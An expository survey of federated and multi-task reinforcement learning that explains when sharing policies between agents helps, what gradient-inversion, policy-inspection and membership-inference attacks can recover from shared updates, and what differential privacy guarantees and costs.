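Averaging updates pulls agents towards a common policy, which helps only if one policy can serve them all. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions. Agent 1 earns 1 for action 1, agent 2 earns 0.6 for action 2, and the other choices earn nothing. If both follow a shared policy that picks action 1 with probability p, they earn p + 0.6 · (1 − p) in total. This total is highest at p = 1, where it is 1.0, while separate policies would earn 1.6. Agent 2 then earns nothing, and agent 1 cannot compensate it, because agent 1 earns no more than it would alone.

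### When sharing still pays

Agents with conflicting goals may still need to learn some of the same things. Two delivery robots with different destinations in identical buildings must both learn which door leads where, because their environments have the same dynamics. Drones in different buildings must all learn to recognise a wall in a camera image, so they can use the same features.

Sharing can also help when data are scarce, even if the shared answer is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent estimates the average reward of an action from n noisy observations with a standard deviation of 1. Its expected squared error is 1/n. If it pools its data with 24 other agents that have n observations each, the variance falls to 1/(25n), but the group's average reward may differ from its own. If the difference is 0.2, the expected squared error is 1/(25n) + 0.04. With four observations each, pooling cuts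 the root-mean-square error from 0.5 to 0.22. The two methods are equally accurate at 24 observations each, and with more the agent does better alone.

### One policy for the sum of the tasks

Zeng, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, look for the single policy with the highest total return over all tasks:

V₁(θ) + V₂(θ) + … + V_N(θ)

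Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and Vᵢ is the return in agent i's environment. The environments may differ in both rewards and dynamics. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each agent can compute its own term from its own trajectories. The agents sit on a connected communication graph, and each repeats one update:

θᵢ ← Σ Wᵢⱼ · θⱼ + α · gᵢ

The sum is one round of gossip averaging over agent i and its neighbours, with weights Wᵢⱼ. The second term is a step along agent i's own gradient, which includes a small penalty that stops the policy from ruling out any action too early. Neighbours receive all the policy parameters, but no states or rewards. In the opening example, agent 1's gradient points towards action 1 and agent 2's points towards action 2 but is only 60% as strong, so the average moves towards action 1.

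A sum of tasks is harder to optimise than one task. A single task always has a best policy that is deterministic, and Q-learning relies on this. The 2021 conference version of the paper, by Zeng, Anwar and colleagues, gives an example of two tasks whose sum has no deterministic best policy. Both agents start in the middle of a row of five cells. In task 1, the left end gives a reward of 1 and the right end gives −1, and the actions "left" and "right" move the agent in those directions. In task 2, the rewards are swapped, and so are the effects of the two actions in cells 2 and 4.

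In cells 2 and 4, "left" is better for both tasks. In the middle cell, "left" is better for task 1 and "right" for task 2. If the shared policy always goes left from the middle, agent 1 reaches its goal, while agent 2 moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agents' total return is then 0.9. If the policy picks at random in the middle cell, both agents eventually reach their goals and the total is 1.51. With separate policies, it would be 1.8.

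Gradient methods can also get stuck when the objective is a sum over tasks. With one task and a table of parameters, a policy whose gradient is zero is a best policy, but this need not be true of a sum. Suppose that the actions no longer matter in cells 2 and 4. In task 1, cell 2 leads back to the middle and cell 4 leads to the penalty, and task 2 is the mirror image. If the policy always goes the same way from the middle, only one agent gets the penalty, and the total is −0.9. If it picks at random, both agents eventually get the penalty, and the total is −1.51. The gradient at the random policy is zero because the gradients of the two tasks cancel. Noise in the estimated gradients would move the agents away from this policy, since it is the worst policy and not a local best. Other problems can have a local best where the agents stay stuck.

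Zeng and colleagues therefore prove only that the agents approach a stationary point, with a gradient that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations. They prove that the agents reach the best shared policy under a stricter condition, which holds if all environments have the same dynamics and the agents start from the same distribution of states. The number of iterations in that proof grows with the square of the number of states times the number of actions.

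In the experiments, the agents communicated around a ring. On a 10 × 10 grid, four agents with different goals and obstacles learned one policy that reached every goal, even when one agent's goal was another's obstacle. But when two agents each had a goal where the other had an obstacle, the policy completed three of the four tasks.

With neural networks, the outcome depended on how much the tasks had in common. The table compares the shared policy with specialists, each trained alone in one environment. The drone scores are the average distance flown before a crash in four simulated buildings, and the game scores are average returns.

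| Environment | Specialist for this environment | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Building 0 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Building 1 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| Building 2 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| Building 3 | 40.1 | 61.8 |
| Breakout | 26.3 | 19.8 |
| Space Invaders | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Pong | 19.3 | 10.3 |

No policy could beat a perfectly trained specialist in its own building, so the drone results show that the specialists had not learned all they could. Zeng and colleagues attribute these results to features that the drones learned in common, and the losses in the three Atari games to the lack of such features.

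### Private rewards, common dynamics

The theory is much stronger when only the rewards differ. *Federated Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Cen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that all agents have the same states, actions and dynamics, and that each agent's reward function is private. For any policy, the Q-function of the average reward is then the average of the agents' Q-functions. This is no longer true when the dynamics differ, as in the five-cell example.

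A central learner could use the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its value:

π(a | s) ← π(a | s) · exp( η · Q(s, a) / (1 − γ) ) / z(s)

Here η is the learning rate, Q is the Q-function of the average reward, and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Two things are missing without a central learner, because the agents' policies differ and nobody knows Q. In FedNPG, the method of Yang and colleagues, every agent therefore keeps its own policy πₙ and an estimate Tₙ of the average Q-function. At the start, Tₙ is the agent's own Q-function. Each iteration then has three steps:

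1. Each agent adds η · Tₙ / (1 − γ) to the logarithms of its policy, averages the result with its neighbours', and rescales the probabilities.
2. It evaluates its new policy using its own reward, which gives a new Qₙ.
3. It adds the change in Qₙ to Tₙ, and averages the result with its neighbours'.

The agents average the logarithms of their policies because the update multiplies probabilities. The average log-policy then changes as a central learner's log-policy would if its Q-function were the average of the Tₙ. Step 3 applies gradient tracking to the Q-functions, which keeps the average of the Tₙ equal to the average of the Qₙ.

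In the opening example, the agents start with T₁ = (1, 0) and T₂ = (0, 0.6). If they weight each other equally, both estimates become (0.5, 0.3) after one iteration. With η = 1 and no future rewards, every iteration adds 0.2 to the log-odds of action 1. Both agents choose it 88% of the time after 10 iterations and 98% after 20. The method finds the best shared policy, but agent 2 earns nothing under that policy.

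Let σ be 1 minus the spectral gap, which is the share of the agents' disagreement that can survive one round of averaging. Yang and colleagues proved that if the agents evaluate their policies exactly, the average loss over T iterations, compared with the best shared policy, is at most on the order of

N^(1/3) · σ^(2/3) / ( (1 − γ)³ · (1 − σ)^(2/3) ) · ( log A / T )^(2/3)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. A is the number of actions, and the number of states does not appear. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 32 times as many iterations. With a fully connected network, σ is 0 and only the 1/T term remains, so ten times as many are enough, as for a central learner.

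A larger network slows learning because each extra agent adds a new reward function that the policy must also do well on. This differs from federated Q-learning with identical tasks, where each extra agent adds data about the same problem. For a small target loss, quadrupling the number of agents doubles the number of iterations needed, while connecting the ends of a line of 27 agents to form a ring cuts the number of iterations to about a quarter.

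Adding a small bonus τ for acting randomly (entropy regularisation) speeds up convergence, so that the error shrinks by a constant factor in every iteration (linear convergence). But the agents converge to the best policy for the modified reward. In the opening example with τ = 0.1, they would choose action 1 only 88% of the time, for a total of 0.95. The number of iterations also depends more heavily on the network. It grows in proportion to the number of agents and to 1/(1 − σ)², so the ring of 27 would need about a sixteenth as many iterations as the line.

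Real agents must estimate their Q-functions from samples. The guarantees survive if every estimate is accurate enough, which for γ = 0.9 and a target loss of 0.1 means an error on the order of 0.001, although values can reach 10. Yang and colleagues also designed a version for large problems, in which the policy and the Q-function are built from known features. Each agent collects its own trajectories instead of querying a simulator. On a sparse network, it needs about

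1 / ( (1 − γ)^(45/4) · (1 − σ)^(3/2) · ε^(7/2) )

samples to come within ε of the best shared policy, apart from an error that depends on how well the features fit. Halving ε takes about 11 times as many samples. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 10^14 samples before the factor for the network, so it is useful for scaling but not for planning. The paper contains no experiments.

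In each iteration, an agent sends its neighbours two tables, one that combines its log-policy with Tₙ and one with the updated Tₙ. Yang and colleagues note that the agents do not need to share their reward functions. But the first message contains the sender's own Q-function, from which a neighbour that knows the common dynamics can calculate the rewards.

### A minimum for every task

Agent 2's operator would have no reason to join a federation that leaves it with nothing. In *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024) let the agents set a lower and an upper limit on each task's return and maximise the average return within those limits. Each limit has a multiplier, as in Dai and colleagues' method, and the multipliers adjust each task's weight in the policy update.

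Suppose agent 2 must earn at least 0.3. The best shared policy then picks each action half the time, and the total falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The multiplier for agent 2's lower limit settles at 1/3, which raises the weight on agent 2's task from 1/2 to 5/6. At these weights, both actions are worth 0.5, so favouring either one gains nothing.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg proved that this approach finds the best policy that meets the limits if all tasks have the same dynamics and some policy meets every limit by a margin. After K iterations, the errors in the return and in the limits shrink as 1/K^(1/6), so halving them takes 64 times as many iterations. Agents that communicate only with neighbours converge at the same rate, but a poorly connected graph makes them slower by a constant factor. The method cannot satisfy limits that no single policy can meet. For example, if agent 1 needed a return of at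 least 0.8 and agent 2 needed at least 0.3, no shared policy would satisfy both.

### Sharing only part of the network

To get the full 1.6, the agents must be able to act differently. *A Privacy-Preserving Distributed Training Framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2021) gives two agents Q-networks with three layers of weights. The agents train the middle layer together, and it holds about three quarters of the weights. Each agent keeps its own first and last layers private, so the two can have different observations and actions.

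On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, two agents with identical environments reached an average return of more than 120 within 30 rounds. An agent that trained alone had not reached 100 after 200 rounds. When gravity differed between the two environments, both agents still did better than they would have alone. The agent that updated first in each round learned much faster than its partner.

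Shi then paired CartPole with MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The MountainCar agent never reached the top. The CartPole agent learned faster than a lone agent at first, but the lone agent overtook it after about 60 rounds. The private layers did not stop the two tasks from interfering with each other in the shared layer.

The agents encrypt their gradients and send them through a forwarder to the other agents, which decrypt them. This hides the gradients from the forwarder but not from the other agents. Shi argues that gradients do not directly reveal an agent's inputs, but mentions attacks that reconstruct the inputs from gradients. Shi suggests differential privacy as a defence but proves no guarantee.

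### Sharing outputs instead of parameters

Agents can also share their networks' outputs. In policy distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs on a set of states. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei et al., 2017) first trains agents on each task separately, then distils their policies into one that works across related tasks without being told which task it faces. A single policy can avoid the conflict if the agent's observations reveal the task. In the opening example, it would pick action 1 whenever it recognised agent 1's task and action 2 otherwise, and would earn 1.6.

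Distillation also works for agents whose networks have different shapes, because only the outputs must match. Averaging parameters can give odd results even when the shapes are the same. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 6, and another multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Both compute 6x, but the network with their average weights computes 3.5 · 3.5 · x = 12.25x.

Recent methods use distillation inside a federation. In every round, the agents send their outputs on a common set of states, called anchor states, and then train their networks towards the average. *FedQHD* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with a single regression. Each agent turns its state into a long list of fixed random features, and its Q-values are weighted sums of those features. The server averages the agents' Q-values on 200 anchor states, and each agent solves the regression to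 find the weights that best reproduce the averages. On CartPole, which has two actions, an agent sends 400 numbers per round, even if its Q-function has 20,000 weights.

Hou and colleagues tested five agents with different random features on four control problems. FedQHD scored higher than distillation on two and lower on the other two. FedQHD took 1.4 to 5.9 minutes per run, while distillation took 10.3 to 52.9 minutes. Their analysis bounds the error of one regression, not of the whole learning process. FedQHD works best when there are at least as many anchor states as features, but these agents had between 500 and 10,000 features and only 200 anchors.

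All five agents had the same task, so the tests do not show what happens when tasks conflict. Sharing outputs solves the problem of mismatched networks but does not resolve conflicts between tasks. In the opening example, the average Q-values are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2, so both agents would choose action 1.

### Sharing behaviour models

*FedGuide* (He and Joshi, 2026) keeps every policy local. Each agent shares the last part of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step. The model learns which actions occur in the agent's data in each state, regardless of the rewards they earned. The server keeps several average models, updates each one mainly from the agents whose models resemble it, and sends every agent its own mixture of them. The agent trains its policy on its own rewards with PPO, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the mixture.

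In a small test with four separate reward peaks, plain averaging drew all the agents to one peak, while FedGuide's agents found all four. FedGuide also did well when the simulated robots differed from agent to agent. In a harder version of an arm-reaching task, its agents ended with returns of around 100, while two methods that average policies fell to around −1,000. A variant of FedGuide that also averages the agents' policies was less stable. In the last 20 rounds of the ordinary reaching task, its return varied by 38% of the mean, compared with 5% for the standard version.

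The gains were smaller when ten agents had ten different manipulation tasks, such as pushing and grasping. FedGuide's average return rose from 767 to 939, the best final result in the comparison. He and Joshi explain that agents with different objects and goals have few useful actions in common. If the server kept the two agents in the opening example separate, each could follow its own best action, but neither would learn from the other.

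He and Joshi claim no formal privacy guarantee, and a behaviour model shows which actions an operator's agent tends to take in each state. Their main comparison shows that FedGuide beats other federated methods, but it includes no agents that train alone, so it does not measure how much an agent gains by joining.

| Method | What each agent sends | Must agents act alike? | Result compared with training alone |
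|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised policy gradient | All policy parameters | Yes | Drones flew 23% to 92% farther; Atari scores were 9% to 47% lower |
| FedNPG | Log-policy and Q-function tables | Yes | Not tested |
| Shared middle layer | Gradients of one layer | No | Faster on similar tasks; the partner on MountainCar failed |
| FedQHD | Q-values on 200 states | Nearly | Much better, but all agents had the same task |
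| FedGuide | Part of a behaviour model | No | Not in the main comparison |

An operator can test whether sharing helps its agent by training a second agent without sharing and comparing the two agents' returns in the operator's own environment. This test needs extra experience, which is scarce in the cases where sharing is most likely to help.

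## What can others recover from what the agents share?

Even when sharing helps an agent, its operator still has to weigh what the messages reveal. In the small examples above, a neighbour or a server could work out a reward from a few numbers. Real networks have up to millions of parameters, and nobody can tell what an update reveals by looking at it, so researchers build attacks and measure how much the attacks recover.

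### Who might be looking

A federation's server receives every agent's updates, and an agent in a gossip network receives its neighbours' parameters. Someone who taps a connection can read the same messages as the recipient, unless the agents encrypt them. An outsider who receives no messages may still watch an agent act or, if the operator releases its policy, try that policy in any situation.

Most studies assume an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, note that this attacker could be a server, a node in a decentralised network or an eavesdropper. The attacker usually also knows the network's structure, its current parameters and the learning rule. This is realistic for a server, because it distributes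 the model. A server that broke the protocol could learn more, for instance by altering the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. None of the attackers below do this.

### Why a gradient contains its input

Suppose an agent's Q-function for some action is w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ describe the state. After one transition, the agent computes its error e, which is the Q-value minus the target. The gradient of half the squared error is then

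(e · x₁, e · x₂, e)

If the state is (3, 0.5) and the error is 0.2, the agent sends (0.6, 0.1, 0.2). Dividing the first two numbers by the last gives 3 and 0.5, the exact state. The first layer of an ordinary neural network leaks a single input in the same way. If the network has one output for each action, the gradient also reveals the action, because only the output for the chosen action has an error.

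Layers that process images do not allow such a simple division, and a gradient computed from several steps mixes their inputs. In the classic form of gradient inversion, the attacker instead guesses the input, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the shared one.

In reinforcement learning, an attacker searching for the transition behind a shared gradient may find several that match. The gradient depends on the reward r and the next state s′ only through the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 4 gives a target of 4.6, and so does a reward of 2.8 followed by a state worth 2. If both transitions start from the same state and action, they produce the same gradient. The attacker can therefore find a transition that matches the gradient perfectly but could never happen in the real environment.

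### Narrowing the guesses

He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attack this ambiguity with prior knowledge. Their attacker intercepts the gradient of an agent's value function and starts from a random state, action, reward and next state. It then adjusts all four to minimise

(mismatch between the gradients)² + λ · (penalties)

There are three penalties:

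- The state penalty grows with the distance between the guessed state and the average state in the data the attacker already has.
- The reward penalty applies when the guessed reward lies outside the known range.
- The dynamics penalty uses a small model, trained on the attacker's data, that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It grows with the distance between the guessed next state and the prediction.

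He and Anle assume that the attacker already has 0.3% of the training data, or 2,000 to 3,000 transitions out of a million. A base station that makes 50 decisions a second produces that many in about a minute. But the sample must be large enough to be representative. With only 500 transitions, the state penalty made the reconstructions worse.

They proved that the attacker's best guess nearly matches the gradient and roughly fits the prior knowledge. This rules out many impossible transitions but does not prove that the guess is correct. The evidence for that comes from experiments on Atari games, simulated robots and a driving game, with three agents and a server. The attack worked fairly well even without the dynamics penalty, recovering 82% of actions in the game Breakout and 77% for a simulated walking robot. With the penalty, using a model trained on 3,000 transitions, it recovered 88%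 in both.

Batch size matters more. With gradients from a single transition, the attack recovered the states of a hopping robot almost exactly. With ten transitions per gradient, the squared error was about 250 times as large but still small. In the game Pong, where each state is an image, the attack often recovered only noise from batches of more than three transitions.

He and Anle also added random noise to the gradients. The table shows the results for the hopping robot.

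| Variance of the noise | Agent's return | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 35.0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% |

No level of noise in this test both stopped the attack and left the agent useful. The test used only one attack, and a better one might recover more at every noise level. He and Anle write in the main text that encrypting the gradients does not fully stop the attack, but report in the appendix that it does.

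### Rebuilding what a robot saw

An attacker that sees the gradients of successive steps can use the fact that the next state at one step is the current state at the following one. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) built TRACE, an attack that uses such sequences. A simulated robot that navigates indoors by camera computes one policy gradient per step and sends the gradients to a server in order. The server, acting as the attacker, tries to reconstruct every camera frame and action.

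The actions are the easy part. The last layer of the policy network has one column of weights for each action. Adding up the gradient in a column gives

advantage · size of the layer's input · (probability of the action − 1 if the robot took it)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot took the second action, and the first two factors multiply to 10. The sums are 5, −7 and 2, and only the sum for the action taken has a different sign from the others. Bhujel and colleagues proved that this method is exact when the bonus for acting randomly is small enough, under mild conditions on the network. It fails if the robot is certain to take the action, because all the sums are then zero. It also does not apply directly to continuous actions, such as steering angles.

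Recovering the frames takes more work because the server must first train a large model on trajectories from similar tasks, for which it knows both the frames and the gradients. One part of the model compresses each gradient, a transformer combines it with what came before, and a decoder reconstructs the frame. Bhujel and colleagues trained the model on 108 simulated scenes and tested it on 12 others. Training took 10 to 13 hours on six high-end GPUs.

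They measured image quality in decibels, as

10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

with pixel values between 0 and 1. TRACE reached 18.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the brightness range. It recovered every action in the main test and took 3 to 4.5 milliseconds per frame. Older attacks that search for a matching image took more than 30 seconds per frame and stayed below 10 decibels. A trained attack that treats each frame separately reached 16.8 decibels when the robot learned with PPO.

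Using the sequence helps the attack a lot because successive frames usually show the same room. In a test with a smaller attack model, again with PPO, quality rose from 12.9 decibels with one step to 18.7 with eight and 20.3 with 64. An attacker that could fine-tune on 10% of the trajectories from the target scenes raised the quality of the main attack to 20.9 decibels, and one that had half of them reached 23.8.

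The results also depend on the robot's network. When the robot used a small transformer, the attack still recovered 99% of the actions, but image quality fell to 14.0 decibels. Each type of network needed its own attack model, and all the tests used one navigation task in one simulator.

### Defences that an attacker can learn

Bhujel and colleagues tried several defences on the robot that learned with PPO:

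- Deleting the smallest 90% of the numbers in each gradient hardly affected the attack, which still recovered 99.9% of actions.
- Rounding each number to 8 bits did not help either. Rounding to 4 bits cut image quality to 12.4 decibels and action recovery to 38%.
- Adding strong noise cut image quality to 14.2 decibels and action recovery to 60%.
- Clipping each gradient and adding noise calibrated for differential privacy cut action recovery to about 20%, which is what an attacker would get by guessing among the five actions.

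These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attack model had trained only on undefended gradients. A real attacker who knew the defence could apply it to their own training data. Li and colleagues tested such attackers on models that classify records, speech and images, and found that they easily got past most of the defences that lack a formal guarantee. Differential privacy noise protected against both kinds of attacker, but it often had to be so strong that the trained model became much less useful. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how well the robot navigated under any of their defences.

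### Updates that cover many steps

TRACE needs a separate gradient for every step, in the right order, but in most federated methods an agent uploads only the result of many local steps.

Bhujel and colleagues tested a limited form of this by averaging the gradients of four or eight successive steps. A new attack model, trained on such averages, rebuilt the last frame of each group at 17.0 decibels for four steps and 16.0 for eight, so averaging made the images somewhat worse but did not hide them. Averaging also removed the order of the actions within a group, so the model could only estimate how often the robot took each one. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong), its error was 0.30 for four steps, against 0.43 for assuming that all actions were equally common. For eight steps, the gap was smaller, at 0.27 against 0.30.

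Averaging over more steps may not hide everything, either. The gradient of this robot's network has 936,102 numbers and one camera frame has 21,168, so even an average over 40 steps contains more numbers than the frames that produced it. The size of the update alone therefore does not prevent an attacker from recovering the frames, although the attacker may still be unable to do so because many of those numbers may be redundant.

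The robot's parameters stayed fixed in these tests, and the steps stayed in order. Bhujel and colleagues did not test uploads after many local updates, training that shuffles the steps, or secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of many agents' updates. The largest batch that He and Anle used had ten transitions. So neither study shows whether an attacker could rebuild trajectories from the uploads of an ordinary federation.

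### When larger batches reveal more

Averaging helps an attacker who wants to learn not about individual steps but about something that all of an operator's data have in common, such as the region, the type of equipment or the kind of customer.

Suppose that a sensitive attribute shifts one number in the gradient by 0.5, and that other differences between records make the number vary with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker that knows the typical value with and without the attribute can guess the attribute correctly from one record about 60% of the time. If all 16 records in a batch share the attribute, averaging cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 but leaves the shift at 0.5, so the attacker is right 84% of the time. With 100 such records, it is right more than 99% of the time.

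Li and colleagues found this pattern across five datasets and four kinds of attack. The attacks inferred a hidden attribute, a property absent from the records, the share of records with a property, or the person the data came from. In one test, a network learned to predict income from census records that did not include the person's sex. Using only 100 labelled records of its own, the attacker inferred the sex shared by everyone in a batch with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Attackers that combined several rounds of gradients did better.

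These experiments used supervised learning, but the averaging argument also applies to policy gradients. An operator that uses large batches to hide individual steps may still expose features of its business that are common to every step.

### What a finished policy gives away

Some methods send policies instead of gradients, and an operator may also release a policy after training. A policy contains information about the environment where the agent learned it. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that a trained agent had in effect memorised the map of a grid, since it kept following its old route even after they removed the obstacles.

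They then tried to recover floor plans from the policies of simulated robots that measured distances in eight directions. The attacker could ask the policy what it would do in any situation. It knew the possible observations and actions and the reward function, as well as some rules about buildings, such as that walls are one cell thick. The attack went as follows:

1. Generate many random floor plans that obey the rules.
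2. Train an agent on each one and compare its policy with the target policy.
3. Keep the plans whose policies match best, combine them in pairs and make small random changes.
4. Repeat, and choose the plan with the best match.

On 20 maps of 7 × 7 cells, the attack correctly identified 95.83% of cells as wall or free space, with about two errors per map, while random search reached 68.55%. Those policies gave a probability for each action. When the policy gave only its preferred action, the attack recovered 89.55% of cells. The result shows that an attacker can recover a map from a policy, but not that the method would work for a real building, because the maps were tiny and the attacker had to train a new agent for every candidate map.

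Pan and colleagues also inferred which version of a robot or road a policy was trained on. They trained their own policies on each candidate version, recorded how each policy performed on all the versions, and trained a classifier to identify the training version from those results. It picked the right version 81% to 94% of the time among five to nine candidates. They suggest that policies that work in many environments would be harder to attack, but did not test this. If they are right, a policy that many operators train together may reveal less about any one site than a policy trained at a single site.

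An outsider that can only watch the agent learns less, because it sees actions only in the situations that occur. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) similarly distinguishes people who see a system's recommended actions from people who have the policy itself. Someone with the policy can also study its probabilities, which an action alone does not show.

### Was this trajectory in the training data?

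Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a particular record was part of the training data. Even this can be sensitive. For example, if a patient's trajectory was used to train a hospital's treatment policy, the patient was probably treated there. Rio and colleagues report that Gomrokchi and colleagues (2023) could infer membership for whole trajectories just by querying a policy, using the correlation between successive steps.

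The same technique can help owners find out whether someone used their data without permission. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on language models that learned to solve maths problems, with a program checking the answers. Standard membership tests, which look for text the model has memorised, work poorly here because the model learns from its own answers and never sees a fixed one.

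Liu and colleagues instead compare the model before and after this training. They sample several answers to each problem from both versions and measure how much the success rate and the word probabilities changed. A small classifier combines these measurements to judge whether the problem was used in training. It reached an AUC between 0.71 and 0.84, while the best standard test reached 0.65. With the threshold set so that one in a thousand unused problems triggered a false alarm, the classifier caught 7% to 15% of the problems used in training.

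The audit works best on problems that the model was still learning, where the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. When the model could already solve a problem, training changed little and the AUC was close to 0.5. The auditor needs the weights of the trained model, the model it started from, a way to check answers, and labelled examples for training the classifier.

The server in FGRPO, the federated method for language models, has the starting model and every owner's adapter, so it could run a similar test on problems it suspects an owner of using. Nobody tried this in the studies above. A single round might reveal little, because Liu and colleagues found that the signal was close to chance early in training and grew later.

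| What the attacker sees | What it recovered | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value gradient from one to ten transitions (He and Anle) | States, actions and rewards; images often failed above three transitions | The network and 0.3% of the training data |
| One policy gradient per step, in order (Bhujel and colleagues) | Camera frames at 18.8 decibels and all actions | The network and trajectories from similar tasks |
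| Average of four successive policy gradients (Bhujel and colleagues) | The last frame at 17.0 decibels and rough proportions of actions | The same, with a model trained on averages |
| Gradient of a batch that shares an attribute (Li and colleagues) | The person's sex, with an AUC of 0.92 | The network and 100 labelled records |
| A policy that it can query (Pan and colleagues) | 95.83% of the cells in small floor plans | The reward function and rules about the maps |
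| A language model before and after training (Liu and colleagues) | Whether training used a problem, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 | Both sets of weights, an answer checker and labelled examples |

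## What does differential privacy promise in reinforcement learning, and at what price?

Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee, which most defences against these attacks lack. It limits what anyone can learn about one unit of data from an algorithm's output, whatever method they use and whatever else they know. This requires adding random noise, which slows learning and can ruin the result.

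### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data, such as one patient's trajectory. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(output from D′ is in E) + δ

This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the accuracy targets in earlier sections. When ε and δ are small, the output hardly depends on whether the patient took part.

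Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's trajectory was in the training data, and then sees the trained policy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the policy can raise the odds by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so the observer can be at most 73% sure. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the observer can become more than 99.99% sure. An attack at ε = 10 may still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out a successful one.

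In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) describe ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use ε between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values at the upper end of that range do not always protect people.

The other parameter, δ, allows rare failures. An algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record can satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n. Designers therefore set δ far below 1/n.

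The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise in proportion to the sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change the result. A count of failed phone calls has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one call changes it by at most 1. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the published count is off by 1 on average at ε = 1 and by 10 at ε = 0.1. Further calculations on the noisy count cannot weaken the guarantee, even if an attacker knows how the operator added the noise.

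Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If a policy shows that a drug works badly for older patients, an observer can apply this to an older patient who never took part.

### One reading or one household

The unit of privacy determines what the guarantee protects, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than ε. In their example of a smart electricity meter, if the unit is one reading, nobody can tell what the meter showed at a particular moment, but an observer may still notice that the household uses far more electricity than its neighbours every night. Making the whole household the unit protects that pattern too.

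In reinforcement learning, the unit that differential privacy protects can be one time step, one trajectory, one user or one operator. A guarantee for a small unit is weaker for a larger one that contains it. If ε is 0.01 for one step, the bound for a trajectory of 1,000 steps is 10, because replacing the trajectory means replacing 1,000 steps, and each replacement adds 0.01.

A designer can protect a whole user by limiting how many records each user contributes. A total limit of k records works, but it multiplies the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, by k. A daily limit protects what a user does on one day but not behavior the user repeats every day.

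### Losses add up

Privacy losses add up each time an algorithm releases something computed from the same data. Ten releases with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. By this rule, training a policy on the same trajectories for 10,000 updates at ε = 0.1 each gives a bound of 1,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise allows a tighter calculation. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses a formula in which the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of releases. At a fixed total ε and δ, 10,000 releases therefore need noise with 100 times the standard deviation needed for one release, not 10,000 times.

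Researchers often use a different measure, ρ, during training and convert it to ε at the end. A release with ρ = 0.1 has an ε of about 2.2 at δ = 0.00001. Ten such releases have a total ρ of 1, which gives an ε of about 7.8, while adding their ε values would give about 22.

### When the action must depend on the user

The standard definition covers everything an algorithm outputs, including the actions it recommends to the people whose data it protects. This limits how well the recommendations can fit each person. Suppose half of all patients need drug X and the other half need drug Y, and an agent can tell from a patient's state which one is right. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the agent can be at most about 2.7 times as likely to recommend a given drug to one kind of patient as to the other. At best, it can then recommend the right drug 73% of the time. Out of a million patients, about 269,000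 would get the wrong one, however much the agent had learned.

*Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) recalls a proof for a simpler setting with no sequence of states. Under the standard definition of differential privacy, the loss compared with the best policy grows in proportion to the number of users. Researchers use two other definitions instead.

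Joint differential privacy requires that the actions the agent recommends to everyone except the protected user hardly depend on that user's data. It does not restrict the actions recommended to the protected user. Even if all the other users pool their recommendations, they learn little about the protected user, as long as that user does not reveal their own. But the protected user must trust the agent, which sees every trajectory in full.

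Under local differential privacy, users do not have to trust the agent. The agent sends each user a policy, and the user's own device runs it on the true state. The user then adds noise to the resulting trajectory and sends back only the noisy version, so the agent never sees the true state.

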